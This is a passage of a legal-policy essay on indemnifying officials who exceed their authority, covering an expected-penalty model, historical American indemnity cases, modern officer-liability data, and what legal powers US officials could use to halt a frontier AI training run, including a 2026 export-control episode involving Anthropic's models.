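So far the minister has had to disclose what she did. Violence in a police cell is much easier to hide than lorries full of medicine. Suppose that an official who hides an illegal act has a 30 per cent chance of being found out. If she is found out, she has no hope of approval and faces a sanction of 150, which is higher than 100 because she hid the act. Her expected sanction from hiding is therefore 0.3 × 150, or 45.

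If the approval rates stay at 90 per cent for justified acts and 20 per cent for unjustified ones, an official who has committed a justified act discloses it, because her expected penalty is 10 if she discloses and 45 if she hides it. An official who has committed an unjustified act hides it, because disclosure would raise her expected penalty to 80. The option of hiding also makes her more likely to commit the unjustified act. The act is worth 50 to her, which is less than the expected penalty of 80 for disclosing it but more than the 45 for hiding it.

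The legislature then sees only the justified acts. If its members forget about the others, which officials hide, they may conclude that officials who break the law usually have good reasons, and start to approve such acts more readily.

Better detection changes this. If the chance of discovery rises to 60 per cent, an official who hides an unjustified act faces an expected loss of 90, while one who confesses loses 80. She would therefore prefer to confess if she had already acted, but she will not act, because the act is worth only 50 to her. The chance of discovery needs only to exceed one in three to deter her, but it would have to exceed about 53 per cent to make her confess to something she had already done.

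*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) examines how the sanction should change when the authorities catch only some violators, and when violators report themselves. In the example, the legislature could leave detection at 30 per cent and deter the unjustified act by raising the penalty for hiding it above about 167. This might be cheaper than hiring investigators, but Cooter and Gilbert warn that people object to severe penalties, especially when they distrust the enforcers' motives.

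| Approval rates (justified, unjustified) | Expected penalty after disclosure | What the official does if hiding costs 45 | What she does if hiding costs 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 20% | 10, 80 | Commits both acts; discloses the justified one and hides the other | Commits and discloses only the justified act |
| 90%, 90% | 10, 10 | Commits and discloses both | Commits and discloses both |
| 20%, 20% | 80, 80 | Commits and hides both | Commits neither |

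When a legislature is lenient, officials admit every time they exceed their authority but are not deterred from doing it, so frequent confessions are poor evidence that the system is working. A harsh legislature with weak investigators does worse, because even officials who had good reason to exceed their authority conceal it, and nobody is deterred.

### Why good and bad acts may get the same treatment

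The hopeful result depends on approval rates as far apart as 90 and 20 per cent. Several things can bring them closer together.

When a disaster does not happen, there is little proof that an official prevented it. Suppose the minister seizes the drug and the hospitals never run out. Her supporters will credit the seizure, while the wholesaler will say the hospitals had enough all along. Mr Justice Willes made a similar point in *Phillips v Eyre* about governors who end a danger before anyone can see how serious it was. If legislators cannot tell an averted disaster from a false alarm, they have to treat the two alike. Whether they approve nearly everything or very little may then depend on whether they feel grateful or suspicious.

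Legislators also judge by results. Gross cites the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's suggestion that American society punishes officials mildly, if at all, for illegal acts that prove justified in hindsight, but punishes unjustified illegal acts more heavily than equally bad lawful policies. Results depend partly on luck, however, so this favours careful officials less than it might seem to. Suppose legislators approve 90 per cent of acts when the danger proves real and 20 per cent when it does not, and that careful officials are right about the danger 60 per cent of the time and reckless ones 30 per cent. Careful officials would then win approval for 62 per cent of their acts, and reckless ones for 41 per cent.

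The careful officials then get approval 62 per cent of the time (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 20), and the reckless ones 41 per cent. Their expected penalties are 38 and 59, so the gap has shrunk from 70 to 21. Judging officials by what they knew at the time, as Jefferson advised in Wilkinson's case, would restore some of the gap if legislators could find out what the officials knew.

Party loyalty affects both kinds of act. If the official's party controls the legislature, its members have reasons to approve whatever she did, and if her opponents control it, they have reasons to refuse. Public opinion can have the same effect. Gross quotes legal scholar Henry Monaghan's warning that politics "almost invariably will sustain popular presidential conduct", even at the expense of an individual or a minority. Cooter and Gilbert explain the general reason, that people who enforce the law often do not bear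 all the harm their decisions cause. For example, a legislator who forgives a flogging does not suffer it himself, and if the victims cannot vote, he does not risk losing their votes.

Even fair-minded legislators may find it hard to refuse approval. Cooter and Gilbert describe an "enforcer's dilemma", in which an authority wants people to believe it will punish every breach, but would lose more than it gained by punishing the small ones. In their example, a lobsterman who may legally catch 100 lobsters catches 110 because he knows nobody will bother to prosecute him. Parliament likewise wants ministers to fear a refusal before an emergency, but refusing afterwards might ruin a popular minister or bring down the government, and the main benefit would be to deter some other minister years later. Ministers who foresee this can go beyond the law up to the point where Parliament would actually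 refuse.

When ministers promise approval in advance, as British ministers did in their letters to the Bank of England, they don't yet know what the official will do, so an unconditional promise covers unjustified acts as well as justified ones. If the legislature has been too harsh, such a promise may still help by persuading a frightened official to save the patients. The prime minister could also attach conditions, for instance that the hospitals have less than three days' supply left and that Parliament cannot meet in time, and an auditor could check both afterwards. Without such conditions, the promise makes approval more likely for both kinds of act, and makes refusal harder because the official can say that she relied on it. A long custom of granting indemnities works much like an unconditional promise, except that no minister has to take responsibility for making it.

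A legislature may use one bill to indemnify every official involved. If nine officials acted well and one badly, members will probably pass the bill for the sake of the nine, and it will also protect the tenth. An official who expects a general indemnity can therefore count on her colleagues' good conduct to protect her even if she acts badly.

A good-faith clause can restore part of the gap. Suppose the bill has a 90 per cent chance of passing, and the courts then use the clause to deny protection for half of the unjustified acts. The effective approval rate for those acts is 45 per cent, and the expected penalty is 55, just enough to stop the minister. If the courts presume good faith and deny protection for only one unjustified act in ten, the expected penalty falls to 19. Narrow terms can therefore restrain officials even when some kind of indemnity is nearly certain, as Dicey argued,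 but only if claimants have a realistic chance of proving bad faith.

### Selfish officials and fair-minded legislators

The model's best result requires a selfish minister and legislators who judge her fairly. In their 2013 article *Inside or Outside the System?*, Posner and Vermeule object to this combination. They complain that legal scholars often blame a problem on officials' selfishness and then propose a solution that requires officials to be public-spirited. Economists had run into the same difficulty earlier. They used to advise governments on the assumption that governments wanted to promote the general welfare. Once they began to explain governments' behaviour by self-interest, they had no reason to expect anyone in power to follow such advice.

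Posner and Vermeule criticize Gross and others who want officials to break the law openly and ask for forgiveness. They argue that presidents who seek as much power as possible "will not admit that they acted illegally", while public-spirited presidents do not need the law to constrain them. They add that these scholars seem to fear that shortsighted legislators will give away too much power in an emergency, but that the scholars' remedy does nothing to cure that shortsightedness.

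The argument about presidents is too simple. In the model, even a selfish official confesses if she would lose 10 by confessing and 45 by hiding. A public-spirited official can still be wrong, and a minister who knows she will have to explain herself to Parliament has a reason to check the hospitals' figures before she sends anyone to break the lock. Posner and Vermeule's argument about legislators is much stronger, because the approval rates will not differ much unless legislators care whether the act was justified.

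Barzun's reply to them, *Getting Substantive*, argues that people in different roles can reasonably be expected to behave differently. When football's authorities increase the penalty for diving, they assume, without contradiction, that players will cheat and referees will apply the rule honestly. Barzun was defending judges, who in the American federal courts have secure jobs and salaries. Legislators have neither, and many are the official's political allies. His argument works better as a reason to have a court or an independent inquiry establish the facts before the legislature votes.

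Rivalry between parties could also help restrain officials, even if nobody acts from noble motives. An opposition party gains by exposing bad acts, which helped the Irish deportees in 1923, but it may gain just as much by attacking good ones.

### Precedent and conscience

The model treats each vote as if it had no effect on the next. But Posner and Vermeule argue that a cycle of illegality and approval can become a convention, an unwritten rule about which laws officials may break and with what consequences. For example, suppose that each time the legislature approves an unjustified act, the chance that it will approve the next one rises by ten percentage points. Starting from 20 per cent, three approvals would bring the rate to 50 per cent and the expected penalty down to 50, which is what the seizure is worth to the minister. A fourth would push the expected penalty below that value, so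 she would go ahead.

Barzun answers that a convention may develop but need not. If the public still regards the act as illegal, perhaps because a court has said so, that belief may stop officials from repeating it. This seems right, and it is a reason to state in the statute that the act was illegal, as Parliament did after the grain embargo of 1766.

The model also leaves out conscience. Gross expects officials to feel uneasy about breaking the law, and Barzun mentions political scientists who think that institutions shape what their members want. Suppose an unjustified seizure would trouble the minister as much as a penalty of 45. Even if the legislature approved 90 per cent of everything, the total deterrent would equal a penalty of 55, and she would wait for the statute. She would feel this unease even if she hid what she had done.

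Conscience can also lead officials to exceed their authority. A minister who believes that thousands of people will die without the drug may value the seizure at 500 rather than 50, and then none of the penalties in the table would stop her, even if she were wrong about the danger. Other officials may decide too quickly to calculate, as General Dyer did at Amritsar.

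## How often have officials been refused approval or made to pay?

The model used invented approval rates, and real ones are hard to find. The British Parliament passed all of the best-known indemnity bills, but this says little about how often approval was refused, because historians write about bills that passed, and a minister who expected to lose would probably not have introduced one. American records are more useful because, before the Civil War, courts ruled on cases against individual officers and Congress voted on their requests for help one at a time. Scholars have counted some of the results, and others have studied who pays when an officer loses a lawsuit today.

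### Captain Little and the customs collector

In 1799 the United States and France were fighting at sea. Congress had banned trade with French territory and let the president order naval captains to stop American ships sailing *to* French ports. Traders could easily evade this, so the Navy Department told its captains to seize ships sailing *to or from* French ports, and to watch for American ships with Danish papers. On 2 December Captain George Little of the frigate *Boston* captured the *Flying Fish*, which was in fact Danish, as she sailed from the French-ruled port of Jérémie to the island of St Thomas.

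The trial judge returned the ship but refused to award damages, as Little had good reason to suspect her. In the Supreme Court's *Little v. Barreme* (1804), Chief Justice John Marshall held that Little's suspicion made no difference, because the law gave him no power to seize even an American ship sailing from a French port. Marshall admitted he had first thought that Little's orders should excuse him, since military officers have to obey, and that the victim should claim against the government instead. The other judges changed his mind, and he wrote that the instructions could not "legalize an act which, without those instructions, would have been a plain trespass."

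Congress then reached much the same result that Marshall had first wanted. On 17 January 1807 it directed the Treasury to pay Little's "damages, interest and charges", in a one-sentence act that gives no reasons. The ship's owner kept his award, the court's reading of the law stood, and Little did not lose his savings for following orders. But the officials responsible for the illegal instructions paid nothing, which is a weakness if the aim is to make ministers careful.

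*Public Wrongs and Private Bills* (Pfander and Hunt, 2010) shows that Congress regularly indemnified officers before the Civil War. An officer who lost in court could petition Congress for a private bill, a statute benefiting a named person. Judges ruled on whether he had broken the law, leaving Congress to decide whether he or the Treasury should pay. Pfander and Hunt argue that this is why John Marshall and James Madison could treat the government's own immunity from lawsuits as little more than a formality.

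Justice Joseph Story assumed the same division of labour when he wrote, in the Supreme Court case *The Apollon* (1824), that the legislature would "doubtless" indemnify a deserving official. In May 1820 Congress had put a duty of eighteen dollars a ton on French ships. The captain of the *Apollon*, a French ship bound for Charleston, avoided it by sailing to Spanish Florida, where he planned to move his cargo into other vessels. He anchored in the Belle River, near a new port that the Spanish authorities were setting up. Story had no doubt that the port was meant to help smugglers. After eighteen days the American customs collector at St Mary's, just across the border, went into Spanish territory, seized the ship and took her back to his port.

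Story held that the seizure had no legal basis and that the collector owed damages. He thought it would be "monstrous" to suppose that Congress had authorized revenue officers to seize ships in foreign ports. His remark about indemnity was only a prediction about Congress, and it concerned officials who act "on a sudden emergency" or to prevent irreparable harm. The ship had been at anchor for eighteen days, so the seizure was hardly a response to an emergency of that kind.

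The case also describes a protection that officers could get without petitioning Congress. Under a customs act of 1799, an officer who had wrongly seized a ship did not owe damages if the judge certified that he had had reasonable cause. Congress extended this in 1807 to seizures under its other statutes. The collector at St Mary's had no certificate, so he had to pay. This protection was much more predictable than a petition to Congress, because a customs officer could know before he acted that he would be protected if a judge found his evidence good enough.

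### Two lieutenants and a general

*Dicey's Nightmare*, an essay by James Pfander, describes several lawsuits from the War of 1812. Colonel Zebulon Pike, who commanded American forces at Sackett's Harbor, New York, ordered Lieutenants Loring Austin and George Wells to arrest anyone whom the local revenue collector accused of treasonable dealings. They arrested as many as nine men and locked them in a guard house. The army had no power to imprison civilians in this way, and the men later sued, winning $6,700 from Austin and $5,700 from Wells. Neither lieutenant could pay, and each spent more than a year in jail for the debt.

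Both men asked Congress for help, and a House committee investigated. The Secretary of War told the committee that junior officers had been right to obey Pike. The Attorney General replied that the order, "strictly considered", had been unlawful. Congress indemnified both petitioners. It also indemnified Major General Brown, who owed about $600 for imprisoning a man named Utley. Brown's men had caught Utley on his way to tell the British where the army was spending the winter, and he had tried to bribe them.

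The committee did roughly what Lucius Wilmerding recommended, hearing evidence on the law and on the officers' conduct before Congress voted. But the relief came too late to keep the lieutenants out of jail. Approval therefore did not remove the whole penalty for Austin and Wells, contrary to the model's assumption. A lieutenant who knew their story would have had reason to hesitate over such an order even if he felt sure that Congress would eventually pay.

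General Andrew Jackson put New Orleans under martial law in December 1814, before a British attack, and defeated the British on 8 January 1815. He kept martial law in force for two months after the battle while he waited for official news of peace. When Louis Louaillier, a member of the state legislature, criticised him in a newspaper, Jackson arrested him. A federal judge, Dominick Hall, issued a writ of habeas corpus for Louaillier, and Jackson arrested Hall too and sent him out of the city. After martial law ended, Hall returned and fined Jackson $1,000 for contempt of court.

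Jackson paid the fine, and Congress refunded it in February 1844, 29 years later, with interest that brought the total to about $2,700. By then he had served two terms as president, and members argued over the refund largely as a judgment on his career. The vote is good evidence of his party's opinion of him, but not of whether he had needed to arrest a judge in March 1815. The prospect of a refund so many years later is also unlikely to have influenced his decision.

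### Three petitions in five

Pfander and Hunt searched for every officer who had asked Congress for indemnity. *Torts Stories After Bivens*, an essay in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports that they found 57 such cases between 1789 and 1860. About 60 per cent of the officers succeeded, some only after three or four petitions.

Roughly two officers in five got nothing, and the rest could not be sure of the result when they asked. Dicey's view that officials could not count on an indemnity was truer of these officers than of British ministers. Pfander and Hunt call the practice "relatively routine", which seems a little strong for a success rate of 60 per cent.

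The count of 57 petitions in 71 years is small, at less than one a year, and it omits officers whose victims never sued and officers who paid without asking for help. The officers whose stories are best known were mostly following orders or enforcing a statute they had misread, so we may learn little from the sample about people who knowingly broke the law in an emergency.

An overall approval rate also does not show whether Congress could tell good cases from bad ones, which mattered most in the model. If a little over half of the petitioners deserved help, Congress could have reached 60 per cent by approving nine in ten of those and one in five of the others, or by ignoring the merits altogether. To find out, someone would have to grade the petitions without knowing the results and then compare the grades with the votes.

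These petitions were a tiny part of Congress's work on private legislation. Keenan (2016), in *Discretionary Justice*, counts 45,937 private laws among the 94,120 that Congress passed between 1789 and 2006. These private laws granted pensions, paid ransoms for Americans kidnapped abroad, settled land boundaries and covered damages that officials owed. The Congress of 1905–06 passed 6,249 private laws and 775 public ones, while the Congress of 2013–15 passed no private laws.

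Congress gave the work up gradually, and for understandable reasons. Hundreds of legislators are badly placed to weigh one person's claim, and some of them will want to do favours for friends. It set up a Court of Claims in 1855 and accepted general liability for its employees' wrongs in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. The Supreme Court later called the private bill "notoriously clumsy". But when private bills disappeared, so did the occasion on which Congress looked at what a particular officer had done and voted on whether he deserved help. (Congress had already skipped that step when it protected Lincoln's officers as a class, in the acts that Randall studied.)

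### Who pays now

In 1971 the Supreme Court allowed Webster Bivens to seek damages from federal drug agents who he said had searched his home illegally. Such lawsuits, known as *Bivens* claims, rest directly on the Constitution and name the officer personally. The court has since worried that these claims might ruin officers or scare them out of acting in a crisis. In *The Myth of Personal Liability*, Pfander, Reinert and Schwartz (2020) checked whether officers actually pay.

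The researchers asked the Federal Bureau of Prisons for its records of cases that closed with a payment between 2007 and 2017. These included 108 cases with *Bivens* claims, and the researchers found another 63 in court files. Schwartz's earlier, similar study of the police, *Police Indemnification* (2014), used records from 44 large law enforcement agencies and 37 smaller ones.

| Who | Period | Sample | How often they bore the cost themselves |
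|---|---|---|---|
| Federal officers who asked Congress for indemnity | 1789–1860 | 57 petitioners | About 40% of petitioners |
| Federal prison staff | 2007–2017 | 171 successful lawsuits, $18.9 million | 8 lawsuits; 0.32% of the money |
| Police in 44 large agencies | 2006–2011 | About 9,225 successful lawsuits, over $730 million | 0.41% of lawsuits; 0.02% of the money |

In the eight prison cases, the staff or their insurers paid $61,163 in total, or about $7,600 a case. In the smaller police agencies, officers paid nothing. The difference between the early figure and the other two is enormous, although they are not strictly comparable. The early figure covers only officers who had to ask Congress for help, while the modern studies cover every successful lawsuit the researchers could find, including settlements.

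Plaintiffs win such lawsuits more often than people had assumed. Reinert found, in an earlier study cited by Pfander and colleagues, that plaintiffs succeeded in about 30 per cent of non-frivolous *Bivens* cases. If that rate held for the prison cases, the officer would pay something in roughly one serious lawsuit in seventy. This is only a rough estimate because the two studies used different samples.

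The prison bureau rarely paid either, because the money nearly always came from the Judgment Fund, a standing Treasury appropriation for claims against the United States. The costs therefore gave the bureau's managers little reason to train or supervise their staff better. Under Justice Department rules, an officer may not ask for indemnity until a court has given judgment against him, and the department's lawyers often cite this to persuade judges that officers face a serious personal risk. In practice, the department settles most of these cases before judgment, sometimes on condition that the prisoner drops the claim against the officer and accepts payment on a claim against the government.

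Cornelia Pillard argued in *Taking Fiction Seriously* (1999) that the officer's personal liability had become a fiction that mostly helped the government. Judges and juries who believe an officer may lose his house have a reason to go easy on him, and his immunities can defeat the claim even though the Treasury would have paid.

Payment by the government helps victims because they can be compensated even if the officer is not rich. *Torts Stories After Bivens* makes this point against scholars who admire the nineteenth-century system, in which a plaintiff could win and then find that the officer, like Austin or Wells, could not pay.

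The arrangement seems to restrain officers very little. Schwartz found that cities paid even for police they had disciplined, dismissed or prosecuted over the same conduct, and that officers paid none of the $3.9 million that juries had awarded specifically to punish them. In the model's terms, bad acts were approved nearly as often as good ones. Officers may still fear being sued because of the worry and the harm to their careers, but payment records cannot measure that fear.

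None of these lawsuits involved a minister in a national emergency, and prison guards and police officers rarely make the decisions a minister would face in one. Government lawyers settle the cases and may never say whether the officer acted illegally. The studies show that personal liability for damages has almost vanished in ordinary cases, but not how a legislature would treat a cabinet secretary who seized a warehouse.

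### Do voters punish illegality?

An official can also lose an election or her reputation, and Gross relies heavily on the public to impose such penalties. Frederick Schauer doubted that the public does this. In *The Political Risks (If Any) of Breaking the Law* (2012), he looked at examples of officials who had broken the law and concluded that voters and the press respond mainly to whether they like the policy and its results, and that officials seemed to suffer little for the illegality itself.

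In February 2004 the mayor of San Francisco, Gavin Newsom, told city clerks to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples, which California law did not allow. The state's supreme court held that he had exceeded his authority and voided about 4,000 marriages. The city's voters re-elected him easily in 2007, and the state's voters later elected him governor. It is unclear from this case alone whether voters thought no worse of him for breaking the law, or minded a little but liked the policy more.

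Examples of this kind are also a biased sample. Politicians probably break the law most often when they expect to get away with it, and those who obey because they fear the consequences never appear in a list of lawbreakers.

Two law professors examined that missing group in replies to Posner and Vermeule's *The Executive Unbound*, and their evidence also bears on Schauer's claim. Huq's *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* (2012) opens during the financial crisis of September 2008. The investment bank Lehman Brothers had failed, and the Federal Reserve had just lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Fed chairman Ben Bernanke told congressional leaders that the Fed had reached the limits of its legal authority and that a depression might follow. The meeting broke up in disorder. Paulson then got down on one knee before House Speaker Nancy Pelosi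 and begged for legislation.

Huq asks why Paulson would seek authorization from Congress if neither law nor Congress could restrain the executive. Paulson believed he was facing a catastrophe and might have acted first and sought approval later, but he asked in advance. However, he needed money as well as permission, and only Congress could vote the hundreds of billions of dollars he wanted. A minister who needs little money to act does not depend on the legislature in the same way.

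Huq argues more broadly that law and politics restrain presidents together. A statute gives the president's opponents a definite rule to accuse him of breaking, and elections give them a reason to accuse him. He cites the laws Congress used to stop President Obama from emptying the prison at Guantánamo Bay. But those laws did not always restrain him. In May 2014 his administration exchanged five Guantánamo prisoners for a captured American soldier, Bowe Bergdahl, without giving Congress the thirty days' notice that the law required. Congress's auditors concluded that the exchange was illegal. The House passed a resolution condemning it, but little else came of it.

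In *Law Matters, Even to the Executive*, Mortenson (2014) uses case studies by Jack Goldsmith, a former Justice Department lawyer, to examine how the government fought terrorism after 2001. He finds that legal limits regularly led officials to give up things that the president and his supporters wanted. Sometimes Congress or a court forced them to, and sometimes the executive policed itself. He argues that this happened because Americans respect legality for its own sake, and he worries that this respect could weaken if prominent scholars keep saying that the law does not matter.

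Schauer and Mortenson could both be right. Officials may obey the law because their lawyers object or because they think they ought to, even when voters would have forgiven them for breaking it. In that case the restraint comes mainly from inside the government, before anyone acts, and the public verdict that Gross wants adds less restraint than he hopes.

Survey experiments can separate dislike of a policy from dislike of the way a president achieved it by describing the same policy to randomly chosen groups and changing only the method. *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action* (Reeves and Rogowski 2018) reports three such experiments on national samples. People reacted worse when the president had acted alone than when Congress had passed a law, and the difference was largest among people who supported his goal. This is encouraging for Gross, though opponents may simply have rated the president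 so low already that their ratings could not fall much further.

In five experiments, Christenson and Kriner (2017, *Constitutional Qualms or Politics as Usual?*) found that Americans had no instinctive objection to a president acting alone. People judged the action mostly by whether they shared his party and liked the policy. Graham and Svolik (2020, *Democracy in America?*) asked people to choose between candidates, some of whom supported undemocratic measures. Only a small fraction would abandon a candidate they otherwise preferred for supporting such measures.

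The first two results conflict less than they seem to. Reeves and Rogowski compared acting alone with passing a law, and most people would prefer a law. That preference may not hold when Congress is deadlocked and the real alternative is to do nothing. A president who acts alone also usually has some legal authority for it, so these experiments tested people's preference for cooperation more directly than their dislike of illegality. None of the three studies described an official who admits breaking the law in an emergency and asks to be judged. An experiment that did would test Gross's model much better than anything above, and a researcher could run it fairly cheaply.

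### Protection without a verdict on the act

American officials now rarely need to ask Congress to forgive a particular act, because they already have other protections, some of them enacted by Congress. After 2001, government lawyers approved harsh interrogation methods, including waterboarding, for terrorism suspects. The Detainee Treatment Act of December 2005 gave interrogators a defence in civil and criminal cases if officials had authorized the practice as lawful, the interrogator did not know it was unlawful, and a person of ordinary sense would not have known either. Relying in good faith on a lawyer's advice counts in the interrogator's favour. In October 2006 the Military Commissions Act extended the defence in criminal cases back to 11 September 2001.

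This is an act of indemnity with a good-faith clause, and it penalises the honesty that Gross asks for. An interrogator who admits she knew she was breaking the law loses the defence, while a colleague who did the same thing on a lawyer's assurance keeps it. Few people have needed the defence. A federal prosecutor, John Durham, reviewed the treatment of 101 detainees, and the Justice Department closed the last of his cases without charges in 2012. But a jury convicted David Passaro, a CIA contractor, in 2006 for beating an Afghan prisoner who later died.

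In 2008 Congress protected private telephone companies that had helped the National Security Agency intercept communications without court orders after the attacks of 2001. Customers had brought some forty lawsuits against them. The FISA Amendments Act required judges to dismiss a case if the Attorney General certified that the company had received a written assurance that the programme was lawful and authorized by the president. Judges could reject the certificate only if substantial evidence did not support it. This was a better safeguard than Jamaica's act, which made Governor Eyre's certificate conclusive, but in both cases the government that had wanted the illegal help certified the helper. The companies' protection, like the interrogators' defence, has no expiry date. A federal judge dismissed the lawsuits in 2009, and the appeal court upheld the main part of his ruling.

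The courts have done at least as much as Congress to protect officials. According to *Torts Stories After Bivens*, the Supreme Court accepted two more kinds of *Bivens* claim in the decade after 1971 and turned down a dozen in the next four decades. In 1988 Congress passed the Westfall Act, which most courts read as ending ordinary tort claims against federal employees for what they do on the job. The victim can sue the government instead, but not over events in a foreign country, most uses of official discretion or the combat activities of the armed forces. In *Goldey v. Fields* (2025) the Supreme Court refused to let a federal prisoner sue guards who he said had beaten him. Many claims like those in the payment study would therefore now fail at the start.

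Lieutenant Austin's victims in the War of 1812 had only to show that the army had locked them up without legal power, but lawsuits that followed the attacks of 2001 were harder to win. *Dicey's Nightmare* describes the case of Jose Padilla, an American citizen whom the army held for almost two years without access to his family, a lawyer or the courts. He sued Donald Rumsfeld, the former Secretary of Defense, and John Yoo, a government lawyer who had written memos on torture. One appeal court said that judges should not interfere in military affairs without permission from Congress, and another held that Yoo had violated no clearly established right. Donald Vance and Nathan Ertel, two contractors whom the army had detained in Iraq, lost on similar grounds.

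Vladeck (2025), in *Bonus 182*, concludes that a federal officer now faces "almost no meaningful specter of losing a damages lawsuit", even for violating clearly established rights. He thinks Congress could easily write a statute to change this. As of 2026, an officer has little reason to ask for an indemnity, and a victim often cannot get a court to decide whether the officer acted illegally, a question that nineteenth-century courts usually did decide.

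Presidents have even more protection. In *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982), the Supreme Court held that nobody can sue a president for damages over official acts. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), it ruled by six votes to three that former presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for their other official acts, but none for private conduct. The majority worried that a president who feared prison would be too cautious, as Justice Willes had argued about colonial governors. But Willes was upholding a statute that a legislature had passed about one governor and one rebellion. The 2024 ruling covers every president without approval from Congress or the public, and only the court or a constitutional amendment can undo it.

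The immunity covers only the president, so his subordinates can still be prosecuted, but he can protect them with pardons. A pardon cannot cover future crimes, but a president can grant one before any charge is brought, as Gerald Ford did for Richard Nixon in 1974. On 20 January 2025, his last day in office, Joe Biden pardoned General Mark Milley, the public health official Anthony Fauci, and the members of the congressional committee that had investigated the attack on the Capitol. He said they had done nothing wrong and that he feared vindictive prosecutions. Donald Trump has called these pardons void, though the Constitution contains no explicit power to revoke a predecessor's pardon. In November 2025, Trump pardoned Rudy Giuliani and dozens of others who had helped him contest the 2020 election, most of whom had never faced federal charges.

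A president can also promise a pardon before the crime. In 2019 *The Washington Post* reported that Trump had told aides he would pardon them if they broke the law to build a border wall faster. A White House official said Trump had been joking. Such a promise would work like the British government's letters to the Bank of England, except that the president could keep it without asking the legislature. The pardon would remove the threat of federal prison, but it would not stop a prosecution under state law. Prosecutors could not charge the president for granting it, since pardoning is one of the core powers the court listed in 2024.

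## What could governments lawfully do in an AI emergency?

An official needs approval afterwards only for acts the law did not already allow. Suppose a company in California is training a new AI model, and officials in Washington believe that within hours the run will produce a system nobody can control. The company disagrees and refuses to stop. The officials consider four orders: pause the run, cut the data centre's power, seize the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which make up most of the working system), or destroy them. Congress has passed no statute for this situation, so the officials would have to find the power in laws written for other purposes. The Commerce Department did something similar in June 2026.

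### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under one clause, this does not authorize any mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models. A commentary in Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created such a licence unless an existing or new statute authorized it.

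Ten days later the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to them. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that another company, reportedly Amazon, had found a way round Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said this workaround made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and had exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also reveal.

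The letter cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation also lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department stretched both powers. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner. The department had also advised in opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

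Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also objects that giving a foreigner access to technology inside the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" it, and someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights. The essay calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought there was at least a "facially plausible" legal framework.

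Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The company argued that the department had exceeded the export statute. A week later the department lifted the controls, and DW reported that Fable 5 would return worldwide on 1 July. Courts often dismiss a suit as moot once the government withdraws the order, so an official can use a doubtful power for three weeks and give it up before any judge rules on it.

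A longer dispute with the same company did produce a ruling. In February and March 2026 the president and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from dealing with it. A federal judge temporarily blocked some of these measures, then issued a final judgment against the government in August, about six months after the first of them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record justifying the measures "slim". Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that a narrower case was still pending in an appeals court.

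The June letter was a case of accommodation. The department relied on a statute and a regulation, admitted no breach and did not ask Congress to approve anything. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Congress therefore had no admitted breach to judge, and the next official can cite the same reading of the law.

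The letter also influenced other companies. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and did not get approval for a general release until July. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the administration now decides what standards new models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them, without explicit authority from Congress. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the government still had not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

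"Licensing" seems a fair word for this, since OpenAI agreed to wait after seeing what happened to Anthropic. This also suggests that a company would probably stop a training run if officials asked. The officials in the scenario need legal power only because the company refuses.

### Pausing the run

Export controls would be little help. Rozenshtein thinks a model's weights fit the export rules better than any other part of it, but while the weights stay on the company's servers, a control on them would restrict only staff who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Everyone else could continue the training. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 would also be little help, because it requires a threat that comes in substantial part from abroad.

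The officials' best argument rests on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities to promote the national defence. The department's regulations let it forbid a company to use particular facilities or require the company to divert them to another purpose. Officials could order the company to stop training and reserve the machines for government work. But Congress wrote the act to get supplies for national defence, and a court might doubt that the act allows officials to keep a data centre idle. Congress also grants these powers for limited periods, so officials would have to check that the powers were still in force.

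The act contains a clause that works like an indemnity granted in advance. Nobody is liable for damages for complying with an order made under the act, even if a court later holds the order invalid. The clause would reassure a company that feared lawsuits from its customers, but it would not protect the official who signed the order.

Officials could instead ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order, which can take only hours. In *In re Debs* (1895), the Supreme Court upheld an injunction the government had obtained against railway strikers to protect interstate commerce and the mails. An AI training run doesn't obstruct rail traffic, so the judge would have to extend the case considerably to pause one. A pause is still arguable on either basis, and an advantage of asking a judge is that someone outside the executive branch sees the evidence first.

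### Cutting the power

The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order temporary connections and the generation, delivery or transmission of electricity in an emergency. These powers are meant to keep electricity flowing, and the act does not mention cutting off a customer. Another section allows emergency measures when a cyberattack threatens the grid, but officials would need evidence that the new AI system was about to cause one.

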